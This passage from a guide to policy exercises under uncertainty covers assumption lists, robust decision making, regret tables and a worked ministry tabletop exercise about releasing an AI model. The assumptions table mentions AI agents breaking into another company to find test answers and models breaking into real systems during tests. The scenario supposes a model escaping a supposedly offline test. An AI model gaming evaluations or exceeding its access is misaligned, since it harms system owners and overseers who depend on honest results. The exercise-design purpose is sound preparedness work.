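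If the list of assumptions gets too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking them by importance multiplied by the probability of failure, but this requires odds that nobody has. They also warn against cutting the list too early, since planners might once have dropped the end of the Soviet threat in Europe as too unlikely. A designer without odds can rank by importance alone and keep the assumptions whose failure would change the most decisions.

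### Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails

A list of assumptions doesn't show how a policy performs when several of them weaken at once. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) dealt with this by trying policies in large numbers of imagined futures, a method they call robust decision making. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

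Their demonstration was about economic growth and the environment. They used a simple computer model of the world economy to calculate how each policy would do under each set of assumptions. They scored a policy by its regret, or how much worse it did than the best available alternative in the same future. One policy, No Increase, stopped pollution per unit of economic output from rising after 2010 and did well in most of the futures they tried first.

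The computer then searched from 500 random starting points for futures in which No Increase did badly. In the worst one, cutting pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, and the policy wrecked their economies. The researchers therefore tried a version that relaxed the target if costs passed 1% of GDP. The computer found a future in which this version failed too. Pollution grew unchecked and caused epidemics in poorer countries, whose leaders cared nothing about health. Lempert and colleagues called this future perverse and thought that participants in a real exercise might reject it without considering it.

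The worst case can therefore be a poor inject, so designers should look for the mildest conditions in which the policy fails. In one group of futures, the No Increase policy could fail once costs passed about three times their past level. Players would believe that more readily than costs at ten times the past level.

### A search on one sheet of paper

The ministry can try a small version of this search by hand. It needs three numbers, all in weeks: how long officials take to recognise the danger after the risk report arrives, how long defenders then need for repairs, and how far behind the nearest rival is. The rule works if

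weeks to recognise + weeks to repair ≤ 13 or the rival's lag, whichever is smaller

Suppose recognising the danger takes 1, 6 or 12 weeks, repairs take 4, 8 or 12 weeks, and the rival is 4, 13 or 26 weeks behind. These invented figures give 27 possible futures, nine for each rival lag. The table shows how many of them have the defenders finishing in time.

| Policy | Rival 4 weeks behind | Rival 13 weeks behind | Rival 26 weeks behind | Total |
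|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay release by 13 weeks | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 8 of 27 |
| Delay release by 26 weeks | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 13 of 27 |
| Delay by 13 weeks, and give defenders the model on the first day | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 21 of 27 |

Doubling the delay helps only if the rival is half a year behind. Giving defenders the model immediately, before anyone has confirmed it is dangerous, helps in all three columns.

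The totals are not probabilities, because they depend on which futures the ministry lists, just as equal odds depend on how someone divides up the suspects. Lempert (2015) describes such models as a way to show what follows from different sets of assumptions without favouring any one of them.

The designer can also use the formula to choose an inject. If officials need one week and defenders need eight, the draft rule fails once a rival is less than nine weeks behind. A rival model that appears after eight weeks would break the policy, and players will find it easier to accept than one that appears overnight.

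### Signposts and triggers

A policy that fails in some futures may still be useful if officials can see such a future coming and change course. They need a signpost to watch and a trigger, the level at which they must act. For example, outside testers could report each month how many weeks the best downloadable model is behind the best commercial one. If the gap fell below thirteen weeks, the ministry would stop relying on the delay and give defenders early access to every new model.

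By Dewar and colleagues' test, an organisation can wait for its signpost only if it will get a warning that leaves enough time to act. If defenders need eight weeks and the testers' report leaves them four, the ministry has to start before the report arrives.

In one example from Dewar and colleagues, Shell was considering an expensive platform for a gas field and worried that a reformed Soviet Union might sell cheap gas to Europe. Its planners named people who might lead such reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and made an extra effort to cut the platform's cost in case prices fell. Dewar and colleagues retell the story from Peter Schwartz, who had run Shell's scenario team, and mention no signposts that misled anyone.

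Real signposts are often ambiguous. Dewar and colleagues point out that one UN peacekeeping mission would not prove that the UN had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. An exercise can test whether officials would notice a signpost. The control team could put the testers' figures on the second page of a routine briefing, next to a company's claim that its lead is growing, and record whether anyone sees that the gap has passed the trigger.

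### Choosing a response by its regret

*Managing deep uncertainty* (i2Insights, 2017) defines a robust plan as one that leaves little cause for regret however the future turns out. After the attack on Los Angeles, RAND's players identified no-regret options, and a regret table is one way to check such options against each possible culprit. In this illustrative table, losses are in invented points, higher numbers are worse, and regret is in brackets.

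| Response | A state did it | Criminals did it | Uncontrolled AI did it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against the state | 2 (0) | 8 (4) | 10 (7) | 7 |
| Cooperate internationally | 9 (7) | 4 (0) | 3 (0) | 7 |
| Harden systems whatever the cause | 5 (3) | 5 (1) | 5 (2) | 3 |

The smallest losses in the three columns are 2, 4 and 3. The regret for each choice is its loss minus the smallest loss in the same column. If an uncontrolled AI is responsible, mobilising has a loss of 10 and cooperating has a loss of 3, so the regret for mobilising is 7.

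Hardening has the smallest maximum regret, but it is not the best response to any of the culprits, so "low-regret" is a more accurate name than "no-regret". Advisers who disagree about the odds can still agree on hardening. If criminals and AI are equally likely to be responsible, it has the lowest expected loss as long as the chance that a state did it is between about 27% and 57%.

The choice depends on the invented losses, so the players should try changing them:

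- **Cooperation becomes safer.** If allies could share evidence without warning a guilty state, cooperating might cost 4 instead of 9 when a state is to blame. Its largest regret would fall to 2, and it would beat hardening.
- **Hardening becomes expensive.** At a cost of 8 in every column, hardening has a largest regret of 6 and still wins. But no set of odds would make it the best bet. If the chance of a state culprit is 80% or more, mobilising has an expected loss of at most 3.6. If the chance is lower, cooperating has an expected loss below 8.
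- **Someone adds a fourth cause.** Suppose a faulty software update did the damage, and the losses are 10 for mobilising, 1 for cooperating and 9 for hardening, because isolated systems can't receive the repair. Hardening now has a largest regret of 8, and cooperation wins with 7.

Minimising the largest regret is therefore a cautious rule that can go wrong, and whoever lists the causes has a lot of influence over the answer. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) has the same problem. It argues that countries should invest in resilience because it would help in many futures between abundance and extinction. Its four scenarios all assume large benefits from AI and vary only the harm. Resilience reduces harm, so it was likely to look good in those scenarios. The argument may still be right, but it would be stronger with a scenario in which AI's benefits were disappointing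 and there was less to protect.

The cause with the largest regret in each row is the one that would test that response hardest. A group that wants to mobilise would learn most from discovering an uncontrolled AI. But the control team should still fix the causes before play and give different ones to different groups. If it changed the cause after seeing what a group chose, the earlier clues would be false and every choice would look foolish.

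### Joining the search to a game

Researchers have used wargames to test and improve their models. Davis (2017), in *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis*, built a model of a crisis on the Korean peninsula, ran a game in Seoul to test it, and then improved the model. The game confirmed much of the model but also produced options and considerations the model lacked. According to War on the Rocks, before paying to program thousands of cases, another RAND team ran a small manual game about conflict in space to check whether its model reflected how people behave.

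Davis recommends his order of work when a model already contains substantial knowledge. He thinks other approaches are better when no good model exists, as is the case for most AI crises. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* similarly advises sponsors that games are particularly useful early, while the nature of the problem is unclear. The ministry should treat its 27 futures as a rough draft and expect the players to find something wrong with it.

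The main practical objection is the amount of work involved. Three factors with three values each give 27 futures, but six give 729. At two minutes per future, officials would need about 24 hours to discuss them all. Anything larger than the ministry's table requires a computer and somebody who can program it.

A long list of futures can also look more complete than it is, because a thousand variations on three factors still leave out a fourth. Dewar and colleagues accept that planners can't know when they have found every important assumption, and Schelling's point that people can't list what would never occur to them applies to people with computers too. Lempert and colleagues asked a group of RAND experts, standing in for people with different interests, to imagine surprises, and then tested the policies against them. The ministry could go further by asking an AI company, a hospital and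 a civil-liberties group to add one future each before anyone sees the results.

The control team can undo this work if it rejects every move it didn't plan for. In *To Hell with the Cell*, Bell and Bollfrass (2022) argue that teams of controllers suit military problems with fixed tools and boundaries, because the controllers enforce those boundaries. They write that real crises are more chaotic and develop in several dimensions at once. An adjudicator in an AI exercise should therefore allow a physically and legally possible move, even if it makes the prepared second half useless.

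It is also hard to show that these methods work. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's value, and they count theirs as a success because planners have found it useful. Like participants' praise for an exercise, this is weak evidence.

### A complete exercise: the policy and its assumptions

The ministry now tests its draft rule on 24 officials in one morning. The designer first lists the assumptions and looks for recent events that cast doubt on them.

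| Assumption | Recent reason for doubt | Possible inject |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' risk reports are reliable | In July 2026, OpenAI leaders handling a security incident didn't know what one of their own teams had noticed in May | A researcher's note contradicts her company's report |
| Evaluations detect dangerous abilities | OpenAI's agents broke into another company to look for test answers, so a score may not measure the intended skill | Outside testers find an ability that the company missed |
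| Rivals lag by months | Hugging Face analysed the July attack with a downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2 | A downloadable model catches up within eight weeks |
| A model does no harm before its release | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests | The new model gets out during a test |

The ministry would have to rewrite the rule if any of these failed. The evidence is weakest for the third, because Hugging Face's experience shows that a downloadable model could do demanding security work but doesn't show how far it was behind the best models. The third is still worth including. In 1987 Dewar's team found that a proposed Army doctrine assumed, without saying so, that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. The Army changed the doctrine to stress keeping that lead, which lasted.

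Someone should also play the AI company and try to protect its interests. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies adapt to regulation and design systems around its categories. The paper offers reasoning rather than data, but a live player can test the idea in an hour, for instance by splitting the model into two products that each fall below the ministry's threshold.

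### Four envelopes

The officials sit in four rooms, six to a room. At 9:20 each room gets the same news. A company has sent in its risk report on a new model called Heron, which it says failed the hardest hacking tests. Overnight, alarms went off at three water companies. The firm that supplies their software thinks its own security scanner caused the alarms.

Before play, the control team shuffles four sealed envelopes and gives one to each room's facilitator. Each contains a different truth:

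- A foreign intelligence service broke in through the supplier.
- Criminals broke in with a downloadable model as capable as Heron.
- Heron broke in during a test that the company believed was offline.
- The supplier is right about its scanner, and the risk report is accurate.

In the scanner room, the first explanation is correct, and the officials have to avoid talking themselves into a crisis. The players know that the control team has fixed the truth in advance and that it may be dull, but they don't see the list.

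At 9:40 all the rooms receive two clues. Whatever set off the alarms moved between systems faster than a person can type, and some of its code contains comments in the language of a hostile state. Neither clue does much to identify the source, because spies and criminals automate their attacks, scanners are fast by design, and any of these, or an AI model, can reuse code from abroad.

To learn more, the officials have to ask. The control team has prepared an answer to each likely request.

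| Request | Foreign state | Criminals | Heron | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company's network log | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual | Connections to the supplier | Nothing unusual |
| The supplier's scanning schedule | No scan that night | No scan that night | No scan that night | A scan when the alarms began |
| A search of criminal marketplaces | Nothing | Water company passwords for sale | Nothing | Nothing |

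Each room can make only two requests before its first decision, so some rooms will have to act without knowing the cause. None of these records contains positive evidence pointing to the state, so officials can identify it as the cause only by ruling out the others.

### The rest of the morning

At 10:30 each official writes down what the minister should do about Heron and the water companies, and the group then agrees on its advice. The adjudicator rules on the results. At 10:45 the scenario moves forward eight weeks, a gap based on the paper search.

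The second turn differs from room to room. In the criminals' room, someone has published the downloadable model, so delaying Heron no longer keeps its abilities from anyone. In Heron's room, a researcher at the company sends the ministry a log that her managers never saw. In the state room, allies ask for evidence before they will offer support. In the scanner room, the company asks for compensation if the ministry delayed its model, or for a public statement that Heron is safe if it didn't. The control team has eight short opening scripts ready, two for each room, one for a delay and one for no delay.

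Some moves, such as an order at 10:05 to shut down every data centre in the country, would make a room impossible to compare with the others. The rule for the thief's early upload applies to these moves too. After the shutdown order, the officials spend fifteen minutes on its consequences, and then the exercise director returns them to 10:00 with that order unavailable.

### Which decisions survived every version

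At 11:30 the facilitators open the envelopes. The officials put their decisions on one wall and ask how each would have turned out in the other rooms. A group that knows its own version well can judge another group's choices, which is harder than defending its own. The results might look like this:

| Decision | Foreign state | Criminals | Heron | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay Heron's release | Doesn't affect the attack | Fails once an equal model is public | Leaves the tests running | Costs the company thirteen weeks |
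| Give defenders Heron at once | Helps | Helps | Spreads a model that has already got out | Does little harm |
| Ask for the company's network log | Clears Heron | Clears Heron | Finds the source | Clears Heron |
| Run the water plants by hand for a week | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Costs a week's overtime |

Asking for the log and running the plants by hand are useful in all four versions. The delay, which is the main power in the draft rule, doesn't stop the attack in any of them. It might still help against a dangerous model that is safely locked up, but the exercise suggests that the ministry also needs the power to stop a test.

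Early access for defenders did best in the paper search, but it could be disastrous in Heron's room. The search had no factor for an AI model that was dangerous to the people using it. Davis's game in Seoul exposed the same kind of gap in his own model. Defenders may also not be ready to supervise a dangerous AI model. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

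The ministry can now go back to the paper search and see how a remedy would affect the policy. If an outside team spends one week checking the company's logs before defenders receive a model, the policy works in 18 of the 27 futures instead of 21, and it fails in every future in which the rival is four weeks behind. Officials can debate whether that loss is worth accepting to avoid handing a runaway model to the water companies.

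In the last half hour, they choose signposts for the decisions that depend on the cause. For early access, the signpost could be any unexplained connection in a developer's test logs. An outside tester would watch for it, and an official would have to suspend access the same day. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to name who will monitor each signpost, because that person is often outside the organisation that wrote the plan.

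A ministry that can spare only six officials can play one envelope and then review the group's decisions against the other three on paper. The officials will feel less pressure during the review, but they will still learn which of their choices depended on the cause.

### How much surprise is too much

Surprises become less believable as they accumulate. If a player gives each of three independent events a 5% chance and all three happen in one morning, the combination is about as surprising as thirteen heads in a row (13 bits). She will reasonably conclude that the events were scripted and start guessing what the scriptwriter wants. One large reversal per session, surrounded by ordinary news, is probably enough for most groups, though this is a judgement rather than an experimental result. Landman's pilots coped with many more surprises, but each failure was brief and an explanation soon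 followed.

Overload is easier to calculate. Six officials with 70 minutes and four injects have about 17 minutes for each inject, or nearly three minutes each to speak. With fourteen injects, they have five minutes for each, or 50 seconds per person, and they will answer messages instead of questioning the explanation behind them. Overload can be useful if the exercise is about sorting urgent reports from trivial ones. Otherwise, the control team should hold back the next inject until the group has decided what to do about the last one.

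Players may also blame the organisers, especially if the twist makes them look careless. Their complaint is fair if no information they could have requested would have revealed the twist. The sealed envelope helps because it proves that nobody changed the truth to defeat them. It also helps to go through the clues they could have requested. The control team also needs a firm limit on deception. The supplier can be wrong and the company can lie, but the facilitator, when speaking as the facilitator, always tells the truth. If players find that the rules themselves were a trick, they may spend the next exercise looking for tricks by the organisers.

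A trial run with a few similar officials will catch many of these problems. The designer can ask them afterwards which event they stopped believing, and whether more evidence would have persuaded them. But players can be wrong to disbelieve an inject, as NASA's leaders were when they rejected the scenarios about commercial spaceflight. When players say that something could never happen, the facilitator can ask what they would have to see to change their minds. If they can answer, the ministry has a new signpost. If they can't, the facilitator should record the objection and who made it, and bring it to the next exercise.
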